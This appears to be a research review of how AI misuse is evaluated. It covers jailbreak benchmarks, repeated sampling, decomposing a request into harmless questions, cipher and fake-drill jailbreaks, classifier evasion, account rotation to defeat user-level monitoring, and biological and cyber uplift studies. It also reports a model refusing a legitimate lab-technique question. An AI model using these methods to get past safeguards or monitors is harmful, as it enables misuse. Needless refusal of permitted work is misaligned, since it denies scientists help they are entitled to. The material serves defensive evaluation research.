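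### Repeated attempts and the choice of judge

A persistent misuser may not need a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. None succeeded when sent once. They then sent each request 100 times without changing it and had a scoring program pick the most promising reply. Half of the requests succeeded this way, as judged by a language model.

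The reason is that models choose their words partly at random. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of at least one success. Real requests don't all have the same chance of success, and half of those tested still failed after 100 attempts. A company would also have a good chance of noticing someone who sent it the same request about explosives 100 times. But nobody is watching a person who runs the model on their own computer, so a test with one attempt per request is too weak for open-weight models.

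The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On another small model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five replies, the science-fiction attack led by 50 points. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

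The choice of judge matters even more. One attack translated requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the replies back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 2.7% with the language-model judge, which also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, and 62.7% with a third judge, trained on human preferences. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request. For example, when asked for a letter that falsely accused someone to their employer, the model replied with one sentence restating the task.

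Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. It is fairly obvious for the translations, but often it isn't. Maple and colleagues' language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, the opposite error from missing harm.

Even a judge who reads carefully may not know whether an alarming answer is correct, or whether it adds anything to a web search. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports a dispute over a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its response doesn't settle the dispute. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower if it produces a mixture of good and bad outputs that only an expert could sort, because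 the attacker then has to supply the judgment he wanted from the model.

### Splitting a task into harmless questions

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that existing tests can't measure uplift because their questions are either too easy or too innocent. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions of HarmBench, a popular set of openly harmful requests, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, so a misuser gains little by jailbreaking a stronger model to answer them. WMDP's questions, which test knowledge related to weapons, are harder but look so innocent that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing, so they can't show whether a safeguard works.

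Brown and colleagues define uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The attacker in this test has a strong model with safeguards and a weak model without them. The weak model alone lacks the necessary knowledge, and the strong model would refuse a direct request. So the weak model, which runs on the attacker's own computer, splits a harmful task into questions that look harmless, the attacker puts them to the strong model, and the weak model combines the answers. The test measures the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and the share the weak model completes by itself.

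Testing this attacker requires questions that are hard, that safe models refuse, and that have a known answer. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 produce 4,800 candidates by rewriting WMDP's biology questions to make them more dangerous. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong and fairly compliant models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 of those that Claude refused. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50. An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, so the starting number is unclear, but about 1% or fewer survived either way. It seems surprisingly hard to write a question that a chatbot should refuse and that a misuser would need a strong chatbot to answer.

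The table shows how often each model gave the attacker the right answer. The third column is for the best of four ordinary jailbreaks, and the last is for an improved form of decomposition. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
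| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 refused nearly every question when asked directly and resisted ordinary jailbreaks fairly well, so a standard jailbreak test would have rated it the safest model in the table by a wide margin. But it answered about 48% of the smaller questions produced by decomposition, which was enough to get about half of the full questions right. On most of the other models, decomposition did about as well as the best jailbreak or a little worse.

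The jump from 1% to 51% overstates the uplift from GPT-5. The questions are multiple-choice, and Brown and colleagues say the weak model did about as well as random guessing, which would be 25% with four options. By their own formula, the attacker gained roughly 26 percentage points. GPT-5 scored below chance when asked directly only because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points if we treat the questions as a sample of similar ones. No expert checked the answers, and three models can agree on the same mistake. Choosing the right option from a list is also much easier than writing a protocol that works, and the multiple-choice format may make the last step, in which the weak model puts the pieces together, look easier than it is. On the other hand, a human attacker could ask better follow-up questions than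 Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that played the attacker, and could ask more than twelve.

The models are also old now, which affects both halves of the formula. A current open-weight model would probably answer many of the 50 questions unaided, which would raise r_weak and shrink the uplift unless somebody wrote harder questions. The gains in cybersecurity were already smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of the questions.

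The Las Vegas bomber is a poor example of decomposition, although Brown and colleagues cite him as one, because he seems to have asked directly for what he wanted to know. The Yemeni group and the makers of Hephaestus, the hacking toolkit in which no AI agent was given the whole plan, are much better examples. For misusers like these, it is much more realistic to assume an attacker who divides up the work than one who asks for everything in a single message.

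### Watching users over time

A filter that reads one question at a time has little evidence of misuse if each question looks harmless. Brown and colleagues measured filter performance with AUC, the chance that a filter rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on decomposed questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

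They then tried judging users instead of individual prompts. A simple version checks a user's most recent prompts, but an attacker can defeat it by asking enough innocent questions that the harmful ones are no longer recent. The better version keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and asks a language model to judge them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small retrained filter. In both cases, an attacker could still cause many more false alarms by adding enough innocent questions.

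Even 0.86 isn't good enough to ban people automatically. At that level, a detector might catch 78% of misusers while wrongly flagging 22% of everyone else. If a service had a million users, 100 of them misusers, the detector would catch 78 misusers and flag about 220,000 innocent people. A company could still use such a detector to choose accounts for review or, as OpenAI does with Astra, to make the model more cautious with some users. These measures harm an innocent user much less than a ban would.

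The method also assumes that the company can tell which prompts come from the same person. Brown and colleagues admit that an attacker could rotate accounts, and suggest stricter identity or payment checks to make this harder. Stolen keys and resellers already weaken the assumption. Still, a benchmark made of single prompts can't measure how well a developer's monitoring for patterns across prompts works.

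### Whether a jailbroken model is a worse model

Getting past a model's safeguards may make the model less able to help a misuser. This loss is hard to measure directly, because few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions whose answers are easy to check. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs and other forbidden subjects, and the model refused 92.8% of them. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems unsolvable, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

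They define the "jailbreak tax" as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share that the jailbroken model answers correctly, excluding questions it refuses. The tax is the relative drop from BaseUtil to JailUtil, so a fall from 80% to 40% is a tax of 50%.

The tax varied widely between jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting an answer. It was small for many-shot jailbreaking, which shows the model a long series of examples in which an AI complies. It reached 92% in mathematics for attacks in which a second model rewrites the request until the target model answers. The tax was no smaller for larger Llama models than for smaller ones. If this held for every model, developers could be somewhat reassured, since a jailbreak that ruined the answers would do limited harm.

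In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making models much less capable. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking. On three of the five sets, each more capable model lost less than the one before. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets, so a misuser would do better by jailbreaking the newer model than by using the older one normally.

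The reason seems to be that nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, which a weak model often can't decode. In a sample of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks that rely on role play or false instructions reduce performance by less than 10% for every model except Haiku.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different attacks. The largest performance losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which a model rewrites the request and may garble the question. All 28 jailbreaks in the later study put the question into a fixed template, with or without a cipher, so a model that can read the template still has the whole question. Both studies found that some jailbreaks barely reduce performance. They disagree about whether more capable models lose less. On that question, the later study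 is better evidence about current models, although it covers only one company's models.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the attacker some help by trying ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and reporting the one with the highest score. A real misuser has no answer key to show which way of asking gave the right answer, but could practise on harmless questions, as the researchers did.

A jailbreak that preserves the model's ability helps a misuser only if it also gets past the safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer do. Against the separate classifier that guards Anthropic's models, one complicated cipher got through 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. A fake government safety drill got through up to 84% of the time and reduced ability by 10–14%. Only boundary point jailbreaking, an automated search for text that misleads the classifier, did very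 well on both measures, getting through at least 92% of the time and reducing Opus 4.6's ability by about 2%. Such a search takes skill and many queries, so the loss of ability from other jailbreaks may still give some protection against ordinary misusers, but not against the best-equipped ones.

Timm and colleagues didn't check whether their jailbroken answers were correct, but cite this study as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve. This slightly overstates the results. Performance fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training fell 40% on average.

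The evidence on long tasks is also mixed. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 describes jailbreaks that worked throughout long hacking tasks and seemed not to reduce the model's performance. The results may differ because of the type of jailbreak, since a cipher interferes with the model's work at every step and a good cover story doesn't. Most real misusers use cover stories, so I expect them to lose less performance than the averages suggest.

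### Fixed attacks and human experts

A benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks so that every model faces the same test. But developers can train their models against that set, which is partly why MLCommons keeps its attacks secret.

Experts who adapt to the model's replies have also succeeded where fixed attacks failed. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed jailbreaks was universal for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for the same model that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI ran its tests in late June and may have faced stronger safeguards, so the comparison isn't perfect. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Penligent says the institute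 found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

The institute's figures also show progress. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. UKTN (2025) describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute still broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to break, and Davies credits the gains to the work companies put into safeguards.

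Seven hours of expert time is a useful measure but easy to misread. These experts are among the most experienced in the world at this work, and the figure excludes the years they spent learning it. A beginner might take weeks or give up. But for a government or a serious criminal group, seven hours is less than one specialist's working day. The figure also covers only the first success against one version of the safeguards, and the developer can block that jailbreak once it learns of it. A misuser has to find their own jailbreak and avoid a ban while looking.

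Bug bounties bring in more testers. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic said a bounty programme for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, though 1,000 hours spread over many part-time hunters may be a weaker test than 100 hours from one good team. A bounty also reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to report, and someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more, has no reason to claim the reward.

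Developers have automated some of this work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which very few attackers could afford. Yet human experts found new ones in hours, if Penligent's account is right. A much larger budget doesn't guarantee that the developer will find weaknesses first, because it has to find nearly all of them and an expert needs only one.

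An expert who adapts is therefore a better stand-in for a determined misuser than a fixed list, as long as they face the safeguards the public will face. Fixed lists are still good for checking that old weaknesses haven't come back.

### When the attacker has the model's weights

The usual jailbreak test assumes the wrong attacker for open-weight models. White-box access is a realistic assumption for these models, and a misuser who can retrain a model doesn't need to jailbreak it, even though Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. In experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, retraining was also one of the methods that reduced the model's ability least.

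Some developers therefore test open models by retraining them to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its open model gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to do as well as possible at biology and hacking, and it still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models at the time.

Such a study assumes that the attacker can remove a model's refusals and has the money and skill to teach it new dangerous abilities. The first assumption is realistic, since people have already shared thousands of models with their refusals removed. Far fewer attackers have that money and skill. Most of the criminals on the forums struggled even to make money from ordinary AI-written code, and they would not know how to run a large training project. A government could run one, and so could a company like those that copied Claude.

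The stronger assumption still makes sense for deciding whether to release a model's weights. A company can fix a weak safeguard on a closed model the next day, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. It has to consider everyone who might retrain the model for as long as the files exist, including people with better methods than its researchers have now. For the same reason, a reassuring result is less of an upper limit than "worst case" implies. OpenAI's researchers found the most dangerous version they could make in 2025, but someone with more data or a better training method might make a more dangerous one from the same weights.

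## Is the novice the right adversary for biological misuse evaluations?

The novice is a sensible adversary for testing whether a model could put a known biological weapon within reach of many more people. In trials held in 2025, models helped novices a great deal with questions on a computer but only slightly, if at all, in a laboratory. Newer models probably help more. But the people Anthropic found using Claude for worrying biological research in 2026 were working scientists, and filters designed to stop novices let some of their work through.

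### An attacker who lacks only knowledge

In the usual threat model, an attacker with little training wants to cause mass death with a biological weapon and would get much further if an AI model supplied the missing knowledge. Anthropic added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (some education in science or engineering) develop such weapons.

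Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty. These levels roughly match OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", so both companies treat help for novices as the first danger to prepare for.

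If a lack of knowledge is what holds the attacker back, testers can estimate the danger by measuring what the model knows. They can do this with question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to an organiser of a later laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026). However, experts wrote these questions, so the model gets a clear technical description of the problem. A novice may not know what has gone wrong or which details to mention. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is a review mainly about the gap between such scores and real-world risk.

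Filters rely on the same assumption. If the attacker is a beginner who wants a known weapon, a developer can list dangerous agents and techniques and block questions about them. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The classifier doesn't need to identify the user, because a beginner has little legitimate need for such information.

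### Novices at a computer

Uplift trials test the assumption more directly by comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. Early trials were small, some with only eight to ten participants, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger one. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm, and "in silico" means done on a computer rather than in a lab.

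Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. Over two months, these ten answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

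Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a difference too large to dismiss. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but that comparison favors the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. An evaluation that tests a model alone may therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse.

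### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the main laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers randomly gave 77 people access to models and the internet, and 76 people access to the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques.

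The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

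The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. At first these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production:

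| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What the researchers had assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Models made no detectable difference to the main result. They seem to have helped with cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Their success rate was also higher, though the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders. Across the tasks, people with models had higher completion at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran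 from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial best supports the conclusion that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that the models helped them.

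The trial's adversary also had some advantages over a real one. He had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't need to buy anything suspicious, and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But he had only 156 hours, while a real attacker might spend a year on the work, and he couldn't study in the evenings or ask another person for help. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate real effects.

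### Bad hands or bad advice?

One possible explanation for the low success rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, models that know more biology may not help much. Participants' opinions fit this explanation somewhat, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

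But many participants failed before they reached the manual work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis of the DNA task by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. The task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them, which could be done entirely on a computer.

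The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly because they had asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them produced the correct DNA, a success rate of 21%, which made laboratory skill look like the main problem. However, many had asked for a mix of right and wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the practical part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

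Those 29 may have been more able than the others, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, the transcripts show that models frequently gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is the strongest reason to expect a larger effect from a repeat of the trial now. GovAI recommends running such trials every six months, which seems reasonable because the models in a trial can be out of date before its results appear.

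Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people exaggerate the practical obstacle too. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but they think the simplest routes to misuse don't require that skill. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory skills aren't rare.

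The trial supports them on cell culture, where more than half of the participants without models succeeded. It supports them less on the complete process, which about 94% of all participants failed to finish. Some of those failures were due to bad advice and some to lack of time, and the trial can't separate these causes from a lack of skill.

Automation could eventually remove part of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. AutoDNA doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work, but the person who requests an experiment there relies on other people's skill.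 Most current evaluations assume that the attacker does his own laboratory work.

Developers have begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that an outside group used harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

### The scientists Anthropic found

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five biological cases. In each, the user was a working scientist or a service for working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of these users intended harm, but it included the cases because the research could have contributed to weapons as well as medicine.

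| Research | How the researchers got access | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, planned for a military institute | A platform serving dozens of scientists, supported by resellers and false accounts | Its filter blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research documents |
| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | A hidden location and an anonymous email address | Two weaker models helped with planning and data analysis for several weeks |
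| Studying how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity, at a state-associated laboratory | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing animal venoms and designing new molecules from them, with state support | Evasion of Anthropic's regional restrictions | Claude helped to build the catalogue and the design software |
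| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Evasion of the same restrictions | Claude helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports |

These people don't resemble the novice. They had colleagues and funding, and in several cases they appeared to have access to the viruses or to secure laboratories. They mostly used the model to plan studies, analyse data and write, and didn't need it to explain basic techniques.

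They were also better equipped than a beginner to deal with refusals. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator returned within days. The developer then tested the platform's system for sending refused questions to another company's model. The test counted as a failure if a prompt that Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. The developer had described this project to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

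The false identities are weaker evidence of bad intentions than they may seem, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned and a scientist there has to hide his location even to ask about a harmless experiment. Other details are harder to explain that way. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. The later chikungunya documents described changes to the virus as losses of function, although the original application had proposed gains of function. Secrecy about state research could explain both, but a developer would have good reason to investigate further.

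Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. Because the search covered only such institutions, the results can't show whether state scientists are more common than dangerous novices. Neither can the five cases, which the company chose from a much larger amount of activity. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check its judgment of the risk. The cases do show that experts with suspicious projects use these models and go to considerable trouble to keep using them.

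### What the filter was designed to miss

The filter worked as intended in the first two cases. It blocked the chikungunya application, and it kept the bird-flu researcher off the stronger models, whose safeguards reliably stop work on making viruses more dangerous. He instead used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judges gave him mainly clerical help.

The poxvirus application got through because it was about weakening a virus. But research on which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. The venom and toxin projects also went ahead largely unimpeded, which Anthropic says "was by design." The filter covers known weapons that a novice might try to make, whereas these scientists were designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons.

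Anthropic could widen the filter, but that would block more honest scientists. Its newer Fable 5 model started with much broader restrictions. In August 2026 the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filter now gets in the way of most biologists less, but virologists, who include many of the people working on vaccines, still can't use the model for much of their work.

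*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example of this drawback. It reports that a researcher asked several models about a technique for breaking open human cells in patient samples, which is useful in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered in under four minutes for five cents, and an expert scored its answer 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question scored by one expert isn't enough to rank the models. But the refusal denied a legitimate scientist an answer that a malicious one could also have gotten from DeepSeek.

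Anthropic concludes that no filter can solve the problem by itself, because a drug developer and a weapons developer may ask the same question. It therefore wants to offer the strongest biological abilities only to people and organisations it has vetted, using information about the account and the institution as well as the request. It already limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 in this way. OpenAI similarly restricts access to its life-science model, and *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide can apply.

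Vetting addresses the weakness that the poxvirus, venom and toxin cases exposed, because it checks who is asking as well as what they ask. It also lets a developer help a vaccine laboratory without offering the same help to everyone. But it replaces the assumption that attackers are ignorant with the assumption that a developer can recognise a trustworthy institution. The chikungunya application seemed to come from civilian researchers, and Anthropic became more suspicious partly because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. Approved scientists could also lend their accounts or lose control of them. And vetting the users of one company's best model has little effect on a state laboratory that can get enough help from an open-weight model.

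### Why novices still matter

The case for the novice depends largely on numbers. The extra risk that a model creates through one group of people is roughly

extra attacks = N × q × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people in the group, and q is the share who would try to cause a catastrophe. p₀ is the chance that such a person succeeds without the model, and p₁ is the chance with it. There are few experts, and they may have less to gain from the model because their p₀ is already high. Novices have a p₀ near zero, but there are a great many of them.

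As an invented example, suppose there are 30,000 experts and 30 million people with a basic scientific education, and that one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. That gives 0.03 expert attackers and 30 novices. If a model raises an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20%, it adds 0.003 expected successful attacks. If it raises a novice's chance from zero to one in 5,000, it adds 0.006, twice as many. A laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would almost certainly miss a change that small, so a trial that finds no benefit to novices doesn't show that they are safe to ignore.

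The argument fails if novices get stuck at even one essential step that no model can help with, because p₁ then stays at zero and the number of novices doesn't matter. Forecasters seem to think such obstacles are important. They predicted that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

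It's also uncertain whether experts gain less. They have less to learn, but Hong and colleagues point out that they ask better questions and can recognise a wrong answer, and the novices in their trial often couldn't do either. Anthropic's assessments have moved in this direction, and it now says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now, although it expects them to be substantially harder to run than the novice trial.

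We can't determine from past attacks whether a novice is the right adversary to test against. Makers of spam filters see enough attempts to learn what a typical spammer does, but attempts to cause a biological catastrophe are so rare that each one could be atypical, and models might change who is able to try. This uncertainty is a good reason to consider an adversary who has never yet succeeded, and equally a reason not to assume that the next attacker will be a novice.

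The standard novice is a poor model for two historical programmes. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons organisation, employed thousands of researchers. Anthropic cites the account of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Some learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A filter that looked for stated malice would have missed nearly all of them, and so might a vetting process that asked scientists about their intentions. The equation above also fails here because it treats every attacker as deciding alone, whereas a few Biopreparat leaders had the intent and relied on thousands of other people for the skill.

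Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is closer to what developers fear. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, after its attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax had failed. Its leaders wanted mass casualties, as the novice does, but they also had plenty of money, their own laboratories, several years and a few members with scientific training. The anthrax the group sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was an animal vaccine strain, which is practically harmless to people.

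A complete beginner would probably have failed long before reaching that point, and a Biopreparat scientist wouldn't have made the mistake. A group like Aum, with some training but poor judgment, could gain more from a model's corrections than either. Anthropic's person with "a basic technical background" is closer to such a group than a true novice is, but still works alone. The Active Site trial also barred participants from asking anyone for help, so it couldn't measure what a well-funded team with one trained biologist would do with the same models.

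## Do cyber evaluations test what attackers actually do with AI?

Cyber evaluations test only part of what attackers do with AI. They mostly measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself, usually with nobody defending the target. In the operations investigators have documented, people chose the targets and AI agents did much of the rest, and many break-ins began with a stolen password or access key. Such operations are far more common than attempts to make biological weapons, so there is more evidence to compare with the tests.

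### The attacker each test implies

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 narrow tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test similar skills. The easiest need only the technical background of someone like a data analyst, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. These levels describe the tasks' difficulty, and no human beginner takes part in the test. The implied attacker is a model working alone on one well-defined problem that someone else has chosen.

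A simulated network, or cyber range, tests a longer operation. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, as if it had already broken in. It faces no defenders and is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

Other tests use real software. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws and measures whether it can write a working exploit for each. FrontierCyber, from the security lab Irregular, uses current products with no planted flaws, so the model may have to find one itself. The assumed attacker here is a skilled researcher with a copy of the product and time to study it.

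OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better on most of these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures in the table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's own results.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench: flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| FrontierCyber: real products | 38% (86 of 226) | 15% (34 of 226) |
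| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages | 59% | 27% |
| Irregular's short tasks: attacking a network | 100% | 94% |
| Irregular's short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% |
| Irregular's short tasks: evading detection | 52% | 51% |

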